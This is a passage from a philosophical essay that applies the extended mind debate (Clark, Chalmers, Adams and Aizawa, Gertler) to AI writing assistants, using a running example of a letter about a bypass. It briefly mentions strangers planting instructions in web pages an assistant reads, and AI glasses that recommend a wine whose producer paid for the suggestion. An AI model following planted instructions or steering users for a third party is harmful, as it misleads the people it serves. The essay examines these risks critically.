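| Past endorsement | Passes, because she wrote the note to record what she thought | Fails when the words appear, though she may already have held the view they express | Fails |
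| Result | A standing belief, on much the same grounds as Otto's | Perhaps part of her thinking as she wrote; not shown to be a belief she already had | Not a belief she had before she asked |

Small changes to the story would alter the first column. If the assistant had written the note by inferring Nora's view of the route from her earlier questions, and she had never seen it, the note would fail past endorsement. If Nora wrote the note herself but now prefers the northern route, she will disagree with it when she reads it. The note then meets the condition of past endorsement but fails automatic endorsement, and she should delete it before the assistant uses it in her next letter.

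## Part of the mind, scaffold, adviser or second agent?

When Nora's assistant completed her sentence about Mill Road, the four conditions gave the result "perhaps part of her thinking". More detail about her habits would not remove the "perhaps", because critics of the extended mind thesis deny that an outside thing joins a mind by meeting such conditions. There are at least four ways to describe what the assistant was doing while she wrote:

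- It was *part of her mind*, so some of her thinking took place in it.
- It was a *scaffold*, which helped her to think but did none of her thinking.
- It was an *adviser*, a source of claims and reasons that she could accept or reject.
- It was a *second agent*, which had aims of its own and acted on them.

The descriptions can overlap, except that a scaffold is by definition not part of the mind. A human adviser is also a second agent, and Clark and Chalmers thought one person could be part of another's mind.

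### Coupled to a thinker, or part of the thinking?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, begin with a joke at Clark's expense: the pencil thought that two and two make four because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that something is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to the thinker. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract aren't part of the muscle. If constant availability, frequent use and implicit trust were enough, a rock that someone always carried and trusted would be part of her memory.

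The 1998 article gave them some grounds for the charge. Clark and Chalmers wrote that a person and an outside thing in two-way interaction form a "coupled system", which counts as a cognitive system in its own right. But Chalmers replies that the argument for the thesis rests on the parity principle, not coupling. Unlike the rock, the Tetris button does a job that would count as thinking if it were done in the head. Clark adds that a notebook by itself obviously doesn't think, but neither does a single neuron.

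This reply deals with the rock, but it would make too much count as the user's own thinking when the resource is as capable as an assistant. An accountant's calculations would count as thinking if they took place in the client's head, and so would composing a paragraph about lorry tolls. If the parity principle were the only test, the client would be thinking about her tax return whenever the accountant worked on it. We therefore also need a way to distinguish a person's own thinking from work that someone or something else does for her. The obvious candidate is how closely the work connects with the rest of her thinking, which brings coupling back into the argument.

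Adams and Aizawa's warning therefore applies to assistants to some extent. Long hours of use, quick replies and even dependence don't show that an assistant is part of its user's mind. A defender of the thesis has to identify a step in the user's own thinking that the assistant carries out. When the assistant completes a sentence, that step is finding the words for a thought the user has already begun. It is hard to identify such a step when the assistant drafts a paragraph on a question the user has never considered.

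### The mark of the cognitive

In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa accuse extended mind theorists of a second mistake, neglecting the "mark of the cognitive", or whatever makes a process thinking rather than something else. They admit that psychology has no well-established account of it, but they propose a mark with two parts.

The first part is non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. A thought about rain has it, whereas words, stop signs and fuel gauges mean something only because people have adopted conventions about them. Adams and Aizawa hold that a process is cognitive only if it involves non-derived content. The ink in Otto's notebook has only conventional meaning. The blocks on a Tetris screen don't represent anything, because they are themselves the blocks that the player has to turn.

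Clark replies by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. The words get their meaning from convention, but few people would deny that the pictures are part of the Martians' memory. Clark concludes that anyone can fairly require, at most, that stored items be linked to states that have meaning of their own. Otto's notes have such a link, because he reads and understands them. Adams and Aizawa also say that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process must have non-derived content, so a process that includes Otto's brain could also include his notebook.

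The second part of the mark is how the process works. Human memory follows regular patterns, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items on a list best, and notebooks show nothing similar. Adams and Aizawa add that electronic devices handle information differently from brains, which is why brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars while the devices can't. Machines now do all of these things, but they may still work differently from brains, and a language model may produce fluent text by quite different means. But Clark suspects that the processes inside the head are just as unlike one another, and Chalmers thinks requiring the human pattern would be chauvinism about human minds.

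Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has non-derived content. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) say that it doesn't. They compare a language model to an AI system that has learned from traffic data to arrange road signs sensibly across a city, although neither the system nor the signs understand what a sign is for. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key parts of several theories of what makes something a representation.

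If an assistant had thoughts with meaning of their own, that would show that thinking was going on, but not that the user was doing it. An accountant's brain meets any reasonable mark of the cognitive, yet his calculations are his own, not his client's. Meeting that mark would therefore be better evidence that an assistant is a second thinker than that it is an extension of the user's mind.

### Perception and action as a boundary

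The objection Chalmers considers by far the strongest is that the mind may consist of whatever happens between perception and action. On this view, Otto's notebook is outside his mind because he has to look at it, while Diva's silicon circuit is part of hers because she doesn't have to look at it. Both are outside the skull, so the objection doesn't depend on treating skin or bone as the mind's boundary. Chalmers remembers the philosopher Philip Pettit raising a version of it after Chalmers's first talk on the subject, in Florence in 1995.

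If this boundary is correct, an AI assistant is not part of its user's mind, however well it fits her habits, because she uses it only through perception and action. The same model might be part of her mind if it were wired directly into her brain.

Chalmers would rather give up the boundary, even though this means revising the ordinary idea of the mind. Otto's entry still explains what he does, as a belief should, and Nora's stored note about the northern route likewise explains the position she takes in her letter. But the reply works less well for the completed sentence. The words "difficult for older residents to cross" were new to Nora, so an explanation of why she wrote them has to mention that she read them on her screen and accepted them, a step that Otto's case doesn't need.

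The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a practical reason for drawing a boundary between the mind and the outside world. Sterelny argues that signals inside the body pass between parts that have evolved to cooperate, but other agents can deceive us through our senses, so we have to be on our guard. Clark replies that people often aren't on their guard. The less guarded someone is towards a source, he argues, the more it works like an internal channel. If Otto began to suspect that someone had forged entries in his notebook, it would stop being part of his mind.

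Clark also thinks the precautions people take are a good guide to how vulnerable they normally are. This is plausible for notebooks, which people have used for centuries and which strangers rarely forge. It is much less plausible for assistants, because a stranger can influence what an assistant writes, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it will read, and many users may have lowered their guard before finding out whether that was safe.

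### When the resource generates content

Otto's notebook doesn't change until he writes in it, and most early examples in the debate were similarly passive. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that theories built on such examples assume that only the person contributes anything purposeful. They mention Lambros Malafouris's account of a potter whose ideas take shape as the clay responds to her hands. With generative AI, they write, the clay is starting to shape itself by anticipating her movements.

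If so, smooth use is no longer a sign that something belongs to the user. A pen that its owner hardly notices responds only to her. Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart racket that adjusts the player's movements to improve the stroke. The player may feel completely at one with the racket, even though it produces part of the stroke. Accepting a suggested phrase can feel just as smooth.

An assistant also selects reasons. The paragraph Nora asked for might support a lorry toll because lorries damage the road, and leave out the effect on local shops. She can delete the paragraph, but she can't weigh a reason that neither she nor the assistant has raised. Keith Butler, another critic of the thesis, argued that outside things are not part of the mind because the brain makes the final decisions. Clark replied that long-term memory doesn't make the final decisions either, and it is still part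 of the mind. By the same reasoning, Nora's power to delete the paragraph doesn't show that the assistant is outside her mind. That power also doesn't make the reasons in the paragraph hers.

An assistant can also fit its user more or less closely, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe this with a scale they call width. At the bottom, the system responds only to the last word typed, and at the top it draws on everything the user has ever written or read. The company behind an assistant does much of the adapting, and may adapt it to the company's needs as well as the user's. Philosophers used to treat a close fit as a sign that a tool was well integrated with its owner, but they assumed that she had adapted it to her own needs. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner with AI glasses who hesitates over the wine list. At just the right moment, a voice from the glasses names a wine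 that suits his taste and his meal, and whose producer has paid for the suggestion. He might have chosen that wine himself, but he might also have chosen one of two others.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, reports several warnings of this kind. Aagaard criticises a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their technologies generally cooperate, and Haraldsen argues that many digital systems bring corporate interests into their users' attention and memory. Commercial influence does not by itself show that an assistant is outside the user's mind, since a person's bad habits also work against her and are still part of her mind. It does give her good reason to be wary, and on Clark's account an assistant that she regards with suspicion is no longer part of her mind.

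### Minds extended into other people

A resource that selects reasons and serves somebody else's interests seems rather like another person. Clark and Chalmers did not think this would stop it from being part of the user's mind, because they saw no objection in principle to one person's mental states being partly made up of another's. Besides the partner and the waiter, they mentioned a secretary, an accountant and a collaborator. The main requirements were a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Clark later said that other people would count only in rare cases.

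Clark and Chalmers also observed that people in these cases are connected mainly through language. Assistants are connected to their users through language too, so in this respect they are more like the waiter than the Tetris button. Gallagher (2013) also defends the socially extended mind, but thinks that an enactive approach, which treats thinking as active engagement with one's surroundings, answers the objections better than functionalism does.

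The waiter stores the customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, which he learned from her. But if he recommends a new fish soup, he is advising her, however much she trusts him. So the same person can be part of her mind for one purpose and an adviser for another. Similarly, an assistant can act as part of Nora's mind when it returns her own note about the northern route, and as an adviser when it argues for a toll.

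Whether the assistant is also a second agent depends partly on whether it has purposes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that working with a generative system is closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook, but they deny that the system is an autonomous agent. They follow Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), who distinguish in *Transforming Agency* between purposeful behaviour and behaviour that is merely "purpose-structured". A model trained on text that people wrote for their own purposes can produce text with the same structure without having purposes of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question by asking whether language models have dispositions to act as well as representations.

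A more practical clue is who starts and finishes the work. Smart and colleagues asked why the search program should count as part of the model's thinking, rather than the model as part of the program's, when the program began and ended every exchange. Nora starts and finishes the work in her afternoon of writing. But if she told an assistant to run her whole campaign against the bypass, and it came back to her twice a day for a decision, the assistant would start and finish most of the steps. "Second agent" would then describe its role better than "part of her mind", even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it had purposes in the full sense.

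### Scaffolds, AI extenders and System 0

Calling an assistant a scaffold avoids most of these disputes. The theory behind it is embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that this theory rejects the claim that any part of a person's surroundings is literally part of the mind. Supporters of embedded cognition and supporters of the extended mind thesis could agree on everything that happens while Nora writes and still disagree about the parity principle and the boundary of the mind, so watching her more closely will not settle which of them is right.

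A scaffold can still be very important. Sterelny argues that notebooks, instruments and other "epistemic artefacts" helped human mental powers grow, but that they increase the load on the brain instead of reducing it. An AI assistant also seems to increase the load on a careful user, who has to understand and check what it has written.

Some later defenders of extended cognition no longer require an outside aid to do the same job as the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes this "second wave", in which tools can complement the brain by doing something different. It quotes a list by Heersmink of eight ways in which a person and an aid can be more or less integrated:

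- the kind and intensity of the information flow between them
- how accessible the aid is
- how durable the connection is
- how much the user trusts the information
- how little she notices the aid while using it
- how easily she can interpret the information
- how personalised the aid is
- how much it changes her thinking

Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't require users to endorse an AI extender's output automatically, and they also allow for degrees. They place extenders on a continuum between outside systems only loosely connected to the user and abilities that her brain has fully taken over, which make the tool redundant. Their account suggests comparing how well Nora argues without her assistant before she starts using it and after six months. If she has improved, she has learned from it, but if she has got worse, she may be losing the ability it extends.

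In 2024, Chiriatti and colleagues proposed the name "System 0" for the AI systems to which people hand over some of their thinking. They described AI as a distinct psychological system alongside fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), a distinction popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In their view, System 0 processes information but can't give it meaning, so people have to interpret the results. The idea draws attention to how much an AI system may have selected before a person starts to think. But a scaffold can select information too, so placing AI beside Systems 1 and 2 doesn't show that it is part of anyone's mind.

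### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo developed their own account for suggestions that arrive while a person is still working out what to say. For example, someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. He did hold that opinion, but he got the word from someone else. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtention", which Barandiaran and Almendros had introduced, for AI systems that take part in forming an intention in this way.

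By their definition, midtention occurs when a generative system's output becomes "constitutive" of a person's intentional production of something, such as a letter, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. The person's own cycle of writing and revising then contains the system's cycle of generating text.

Besides width, they describe depth, which increases as the person and the system exchange smaller pieces. At the shallow end, the system supplies a finished text or a whole paragraph, which they call conversation. Midtention involves smaller pieces, down to single words and letters. An exchange of brain signals would be deeper still. So Nora's completed sentence is midtention, while the paragraph about tolls is part of a conversation. Midtention also happens between people, for instance when jazz musicians improvise together.

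This describes sentence completion better than "adviser" does, because the speaker at the conference doesn't weigh the word "abstruse" as he would weigh advice. It also describes it better than "scaffold", because the colleague supplied some of the content. But Adams and Aizawa want to know how to tell whether an outside contribution is constitutive of someone's thinking or only influences it, and the definition uses the word "constitutive" without explaining how to tell. The sense of authorship doesn't help much either. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo themselves say that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse, and the diner might sincerely feel that he chose the wine.

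### Intervening on both sides

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes an experimental test of whether an AI system is part of a user's mind. The test uses the criterion of mutual manipulability, which Kaplan applied to the boundaries of cognition in 2012. Under this criterion, a component is part of a mechanism if changing the component changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes the component. Researchers would alter the model's memory, context or training and see whether the person's reasoning changed. They would also alter the person's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs and internal activity changed.

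*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* doesn't describe a finished experiment, but in one possible experiment, volunteers would write letters about a local dispute while sentence completion is switched on.

1. For half of them, the researchers adjust the assistant so that it favours economic reasons over safety reasons. Afterwards, everyone argues the case aloud without the assistant. The letters alone would not be enough, because a suggestion that a writer accepted would appear in the letter even if it had no effect on her thinking.
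2. In another session, the researchers leave the assistant alone and change the writer's goal, for example from persuading the council to informing a neighbour. They then record whether the suggestions change as she writes.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments came close to the first half, but they measured people's answers, not the reasoning behind them.

Most assistants would probably pass both halves of the test, but so would a human accountant. If someone gives the accountant the wrong tax tables, the client's plans change, and if the client decides to retire early, the accountant's calculations change. Passing therefore shows two-way coupling, which Adams and Aizawa say is not enough. The researchers must also decide which mechanism they are testing. If it is "Nora and her assistant writing a letter", the assistant is part of it by definition. If it is "Nora's thinking", they need some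 idea, before they start, of where her thinking stops.

To make the test stricter, the proposal also requires high integration on Heersmink's eight dimensions, but it sets no threshold. A comparison group of volunteers who wrote the same letters with a human adviser would help more. If their results were the same, the experiment would give no reason to describe the assistant as part of the writer's mind. A difference would be more informative, especially if changes to the assistant affected how writers formed a sentence, while changes to the adviser affected only what they decided after listening.

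### Choosing a description

We should choose among these four descriptions separately for each use of an assistant. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) cite research that found at least five ways academic users relate to AI systems as sources of knowledge, and they object to treating these as a single phenomenon.

| Description | What favours it | What counts against it |
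|---|---|---|
| Part of the mind | The assistant carries out a step in a thought the user is already forming, or returns a view she stored, and she carries on without assessing it | She stops to judge the suggestion, or a human adviser would affect her thinking in the same way; the perception and action objection, if sound, rules it out entirely |
| Scaffold | The assistant makes her own reasoning easier, for example by listing her points or keeping her notes in order | It supplies claims or reasons that she didn't have |
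| Adviser | It supplies claims or reasons that are new to her, and she can ask whether they are any good | The contribution is too small or too quick for her to consider separately |
| Second agent | It pursues a goal through many steps, adjusts when something goes wrong, and turns to her only now and then | It does nothing between her requests, or its apparent goals change with the wording of the prompt |

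When the evidence is mixed and the text contains new claims, it is usually safest to treat the assistant as an adviser. If Nora does this when the assistant is really part of her mind, she loses a little time checking sentences she could have trusted. If she treats an adviser as part of her mind, she may defend the toll to the council as her own considered view without having considered it.

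## When is the assistant's output the user's belief?

Nora can send the council a paragraph in favour of a lorry toll without believing there should be one. Or the paragraph may have persuaded her, or expressed an opinion she already held. The letter reads the same in each case, so the council can't tell from the text which is true.

### Before, on reading, or not at all

We need to decide claim by claim whether the assistant's output is the user's belief, because a paragraph can mix claims she has believed for years with claims that are new to her.

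1. *Did she believe it before the assistant's words appeared?* Ask what she would have said on the subject, using a question that doesn't give the claim away. If she would have stated the claim, or was already acting on it, she believed it. If she would have had to look it up, she believed it only if the place where she would have looked meets the four conditions, including past endorsement.
2. *If not, did she come to believe it on reading it?* See whether she now uses the claim away from the text. She might repeat it to someone she isn't trying to persuade, rely on it in a decision, or change her mind about something else because of it.
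3. *If neither, she only let it stand.* She was willing for the text to contain the claim, perhaps because it sounded right or helped her case.

The wording of the question matters because people can easily mistake a readiness to agree for a belief. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, draw this distinction using the example of a man with a phone book. He is disposed to believe any number in it but has never had most of them in mind. Likewise, if someone asks Nora whether older people find Mill Road hard to cross, she may say yes and form the belief only then.

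*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets conditions for saying that someone has handed the forming of a belief over to an AI system. The user's belief must depend on the system's output, she must reason from the belief or act on it, and it must continue to guide her later in other situations. These conditions are close to the signs that she came to believe a claim when she read it. Her belief can depend on the output even if she feels that she made up her own mind, because dependence concerns what caused the belief.

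Conduct can be hard to interpret. In an example that Guingrich and colleagues count as belief offloading, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket. She keeps shopping there, and in time she and others come to see her as a Waitrose sort of person, although her own views might have led her to a cheaper shop. But she may have no opinion about supermarkets and simply have got into a habit.

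What people say is also uncertain evidence of what they believe. In a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Weiskopf points out that someone who guesses "heads" before a coin lands commits himself verbally to heads without believing the coin will land that way.

### The three parts of the letter

If Nora can still explain without help why she opposes the northern route, she already held that belief before the assistant returned her note. If she has forgotten, the answer depends on whether the extended mind thesis is true. A defender of the thesis will say that she held the belief all along, as Otto did, while a critic will say that she lost it and formed it again when she read the note.

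Whether the completed sentence states Nora's belief depends on what she already thought about Mill Road. Suppose she always walks her father to the traffic lights because he can't get across by the bus stop. Then she already believed more or less what the assistant suggested, and it supplied only the words. But if she was going to complain about the noise, the claim about older residents was new to her. She may have believed it as soon as she saw it, because it is very plausible, or she may have pressed the key just to finish the sentence. It would help to ask her the next day what is wrong with the traffic on Mill Road.

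She had never considered the toll, so she had no earlier belief about it. Sending the letter doesn't show that she has one now, because she was trying to win an argument. Defending the toll over dinner would be better evidence, as would starting to wonder whether the town's parking charges were fair. But if she hears that the toll would cost more to collect than it would raise, and deletes the paragraph without feeling that she was wrong about anything, then she had let it stand without believing it.

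A claim that Nora only let stand can later pass for her belief. Suppose the assistant saves the letter and, a year later, includes the toll in a list of her views. Carter and Kallestrup note that the original endorsement may involve only acceptance, which is less demanding than belief. The toll could then meet the condition of past endorsement, though it could not on Chalmers's reading, which requires conscious belief. Chalmers's reading is better here, because otherwise careless editing could give Nora standing beliefs that she never held.

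### When an update changes the answer overnight

Twin Otto has a false belief about the museum's location because he himself wrote down the wrong street. But an assistant's answer to a question can change when the company updates it, while the user is asleep and has learned nothing new. If the old answer was her belief, it is unclear what she believes when she wakes up.

Clark and Chalmers asked in 1998 whether Otto would believe information that someone had inserted by tampering with his notebook, and they left the question open. A defender of the extended mind thesis could reply that stored information counts as a person's belief only if she has already accepted it. On that view, when an assistant is updated, the user doesn't believe its new answer until she reads it. The update could still remove a belief, much as forgetting does, but only if she had accepted a particular item, such as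 a note, that the new version drops or rewrites.

A defender who drops the past endorsement requirement has to say that the user's belief changed, though not for any reason of her own. A head injury can also change beliefs this way, so the claim is less absurd than it sounds. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. By that standard, a company that changes an assistant's answers may be doing something close to altering its users' memories.

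Guingrich and colleagues warn that, because most people use one of a few models, an update could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction. They mean people who ask questions and accept the answers. If belief didn't require past endorsement, an update would immediately change the beliefs of everyone who relied on the model in the right way, even before they asked it anything. The number of people affected is a good reason to keep the requirement.

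Critics can give a simpler description of the update, in which the user still believes that her assistant usually gets such things right and only the answer she would read has changed. This is the "Otto 2-step" again, but it is more convincing here because a user who knows that companies update their models probably does have beliefs about her assistant, as she might about a newspaper.

Weiskopf makes a different objection in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*. He argues that genuine beliefs are integrated with one another and respond to changes in the person's other beliefs, while information stored in the environment doesn't. If Inga hears that the museum has moved to Queens, she also drops her plan to have lunch near the old site on 53rd Street. Otto can write the new address in his notebook and still have the lunch plan on another page. Updating an assistant has the same problem, because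 it changes an answer but not the conclusions the user has already drawn from the old one.

An assistant could do better than a notebook here. A model that reads all of Nora's notes before it answers can work out what follows from a new one, although it can use only what she has told it. People don't integrate their beliefs perfectly either, and can go for years without noticing that two of them conflict. Weiskopf's objection is therefore strongest against a passive store such as a notebook. He concludes that extended mental states are possible but either rare or nonexistent.

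### Gertler's argument for a narrow mind

The philosopher Brie Gertler accepts much of the argument about Otto but thinks it proves something else. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, a draft paper, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The records in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining what he does as the standing beliefs in his brain.
2. The standing beliefs in his brain are mental states of his.
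3. Anything that plays the same part as one of his mental states is also one of his mental states.
4. So the records are mental states of his.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Most critics deny that the notebook plays the same part as a belief. Gertler instead rejects premise 2. She holds that, strictly speaking, only occurrent states belong to the mind, meaning the thoughts, sensations and desires a person is having now. On her view, standing beliefs count as mental only derivatively, because they can become conscious thoughts or shape them. In the published version, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), she concludes that the mind is much narrower than people ordinarily believe.

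One of her reasons is that Twin Otto's notebook affects where he walks only by giving him a conscious belief when he reads it. If he misread its "51st" as "53rd", he would walk the same way as Otto. So once we know what each man consciously believes as he sets off, his notebook adds nothing to the explanation of where he walks.

Another reason concerns Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon is always there, Elsa can't help accepting the beliefs it gives her, and she once gave it blanket permission to choose them. Gertler argues that the demon meets all four conditions and would therefore be part of Elsa's mind. Yet when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the right answer is surely yes. A defender can reply that blanket permission isn't enough, because past endorsement has to apply to each belief separately. The example still fits a user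 who tells her assistant to decide what she should think about local politics.

Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like this. They called it extreme but admitted that it might be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief. They mainly objected that it would shrink the self into "a mere bundle of occurrent states", with nothing to hold a person together over time. Gertler compares a person's conscious thoughts to cars made by one factory. The cars belong together because the same factory made them, although the factory isn't a car. Similarly, a person's thoughts belong together because they come from one continuing organism.

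If Gertler is right, no assistant holds any of its user's beliefs, however well it meets the four conditions, and neither does the user's own memory. Nora's note about the allotments and her memory of them would have the same status, since each can cause a conscious belief and neither is one. The puzzle about updates also disappears, because the sleeping user had no belief for the company to change. We could still ask which opinions Nora brought to the letter and which she got from it, but the ones she brought wouldn't be part of her mind when she wasn't thinking of them.

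Keeping notebooks out of the mind this way has a consequence that is hard to accept, which is that Inga would not, strictly, believe anything about 53rd Street until she thought of it. Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, separates a claim about where the physical basis of the mind is from a claim about how we conceive of standing states. Gertler's dispute with Clark and Chalmers is largely about the second claim, so better evidence about how people use assistants won't settle it.

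### Finding out what one thinks

If someone asks Nora whether she likes the northern route, she can normally just say. To find out what her assistant would write about tolls, she has to ask it and read the reply, as anyone else would.

Gertler builds an objection on this difference. In the example, Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share one notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the entries are beliefs, they belong to both men, and Ingo can find out what Otto believes the same way Otto does, by reading the notebook. But people ordinarily suppose they have a way of knowing their own minds that nobody else has.

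Ingo also needs to know that the notebook plays the right part in Otto's life, but Gertler argues that Otto relies on an assumption about this too. In Gertler's example, someone secretly swaps the notebook for an hour with one that gives 51st Street. The substitute isn't there long enough for its contents to become Otto's beliefs, so if he reads it to find out what he has believed all along, he gets the wrong answer. A user who consults her assistant's memory to find out what she thinks makes the same assumption, and an update can make it false.

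A defender can reply that people have no special access to their standing beliefs anyway, only to what they are thinking now. To find out what they believe, they search their memories and sometimes get the wrong answer. Gertler agrees that the ordinary idea fits conscious states best. The reply works fairly well for a note that Nora wrote, since she may recognise the view as hers, but badly for the toll paragraph. If she reads that paragraph to discover her opinion, she has no earlier opinion to check it against, and reading it may create the opinion she thinks she is discovering.

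People may also mistake access to information for knowledge of their own, which is how Fisher and colleagues interpreted their research on internet searching. *Is Searching the Internet Making us Intellectually Arrogant* (2017), a set of slides for a talk, objects that this interpretation assumes all thinking happens inside the person. If some thinking happens outside, the searchers may not be confused. But this defence can cover answers they haven't yet looked up only if it drops the requirement that a person has endorsed the information in the past. Without that requirement, the problem of cognitive bloat returns, and too much information counts as the person's beliefs.

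### From belief to knowledge

Suppose Nora reads in the toll paragraph that lorries cause most of the wear on the town's roads, and immediately believes it. If the claim is true, does she know it?

Many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she is right at least partly because of her own ability. Their standard example is Keith Lehrer's TrueTemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know that the device is there and can't say why he is right. Nearly all philosophers who work on knowledge deny that he knows the temperature, because he deserves no credit for getting it right.

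Duncan Pritchard, Orestis Palermos and J. Adam Carter have applied this idea to outside resources. In their view, a process that runs partly outside a person gives her knowledge only if she has integrated it into her cognitive character, the abilities and habits by which she forms beliefs. She then deserves credit for the result, as she would for remembering or calculating it. This requirement can be easy to meet. In her NDPR review of the essay collection *Extended Epistemology* (2018), Deborah Tollefsen reports Pritchard's view that a child could gain knowledge by looking through night-vision glasses without reflecting on how they work. Pritchard wants more from education, because understanding takes active, critical reflection.

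Carter and Kallestrup argue that knowledge requires more integration than belief. Their example is a man whose family has a memory chip put in his brain while he is asleep and never tells him. The chip does for him what the notebook does for Otto, and he thinks he is remembering things. They accept that the chip could be part of his thinking, but deny that he knows what it gives him because, like TrueTemp, he doesn't know why he is right. To know it, he would have to be aware of the chip and accept that it is reliable.

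Carter and Kallestrup argue that only a few basic ways of forming beliefs, such as perception, can do without this kind of backing, and a newly installed chip isn't one of them. They say this in reply to the objection that the requirement may seem unfair to him, since nobody has to know about the hippocampus to remember things.

Someone who asks an assistant a question knows that it is there, so she is better placed than the man with the chip. It is harder for her to tell whether it is reliable on the subject. Nora, for example, has never had any of its answers about tolls checked. A writer who accepts dozens of sentence completions may also forget which claims came from the assistant and, like the man with the chip, think she is remembering them.

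If an assistant can give its user knowledge, it might seem to give her a great deal at once. Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, discusses the worry that online sources could make a person nearly omniscient about some subject. Smart describes Gustav, who wears a headset that identifies the paintings he looks at, and Frida, who recognises the same paintings from memory. Since they give the same answers, both may seem to know what the paintings are.

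On Carter and Kallestrup's view, Gustav can gain such knowledge one painting at a time, as he accepts each answer. He wouldn't know about every painting in the gallery when he walked in, because he has no standing beliefs about paintings he has never looked up. Likewise, an assistant can greatly increase what Nora is able to find out without her knowing all of it beforehand.

### Taking an assistant's word for it

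People also learn a lot by being told. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station and gets a correct answer normally comes to know the way. The stranger deserves most of the credit, but nobody thinks he has become part of the visitor's cognitive character. Such testimony is a problem for strict versions of the credit view. It is less of a problem for versions in which the visitor's own ability, such as her sense of whom to ask, has to explain only part of her success.

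Nora's belief about road wear looks more like testimony than memory. If a councillor asks how she knows, "my assistant told me" is an honest answer, and he may reasonably ask where the assistant got it. If she had collected traffic counts herself and used the assistant to add them up by a method she understood, she could fairly say "I worked it out."

But an assistant differs from a witness, who normally passes on something he believes. Guingrich and colleagues argue that an AI system instead generates and frames claims in ways that the user would not have arrived at alone. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), Freiman rejects both testimony and reading an instrument, such as a thermometer, as models for beliefs that users get from an AI. In *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024), Iizuka also finds problems with both models, and proposes a classification that depends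 less on the properties of the AI. Testimony is still a useful model for the toll paragraph, because Nora needs some reason to trust the assistant on this subject, as she would with a witness.

### Is trust and glue a guide to knowledge?

Aizawa argues that Clark's "trust and glue" conditions, which leave out past endorsement, are not a good way to tell when someone has integrated a resource well enough to know things by it. He uses an example that Tollefsen recounts. Opie studies hard for an exam and gets 92. Otis skips the classes, copies the material onto cards, looks at them secretly during the exam and also gets 92. When the professor questions him, Otis says that his cards meet the trust and glue conditions and are no different from the calculators that every student was allowed to use, but she fails him.

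The example is less decisive than it looks, because cards that Otis made for one exam are hardly a constant in his life. Tollefsen adds that credit may work differently in education, where exams often test what students can do without their notes.

TrueTemp is a clearer counterexample. Carter and Kallestrup observe that his device is always available and easy to use, and that he accepts its readings automatically, yet he doesn't know the temperature. They conclude that the conditions aren't sufficient, and they don't think the conditions are necessary either. If Otto's notebook covered only minor matters, he would seldom open it, but it could still be part of his memory.

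Automatic endorsement is an especially poor guide to knowledge. Isaac Record and Boaz Miller examined how people drive with a phone's satellite navigation and found that drivers don't simply trust it. Record and Miller argue that users have a responsibility to check their technology, particularly when the stakes are high. If Nora checks the claim about road wear against the council's own figures, she fails the condition of automatic endorsement but is better placed to know that the claim is true.

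Carter and Kallestrup also suggest, in an essay that Tollefsen reviews, that a person must have a reliable and non-circular basis for thinking that the resource is reliable. Otto would struggle to meet this condition, because he can't check the notebook against itself and his memory is too poor to confirm its contents. Nora can check the assistant's output against her own memory and the council's figures, or ask neighbours who have lived beside Mill Road for decades. She would be in Otto's position only if she checked the assistant by asking it whether it was right.

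## How to measure whether co-writing changed the writer's opinion

Suppose that a month after sending her letter, Nora still favours a lorry toll. The assistant's paragraph may have persuaded her, but she also spent an afternoon thinking about traffic and might have reached the same view with a pen and paper. Nobody can rerun her afternoon without the assistant. But researchers can test whether co-writing (producing a text in which some words come from the writer and some from an assistant) changes opinions on average. They can give an assistant to some people and not to others, and compare what the groups think afterwards.

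### The design

Such a study needs at least five things:

1. *An assistant that favours one side.* If half its suggestions pointed each way, their effects could cancel out. Researchers usually give the model hidden instructions to argue for one answer, and then check that it does.
2. *Random assignment.* If participants chose for themselves, people who like technology might pick the assistant and also think well of social media. Chance makes the groups similar on average before anyone starts writing.
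3. *A control group.* Writing about a question can change a person's mind without any help from a machine, so some participants have to write about it without the biased assistant.
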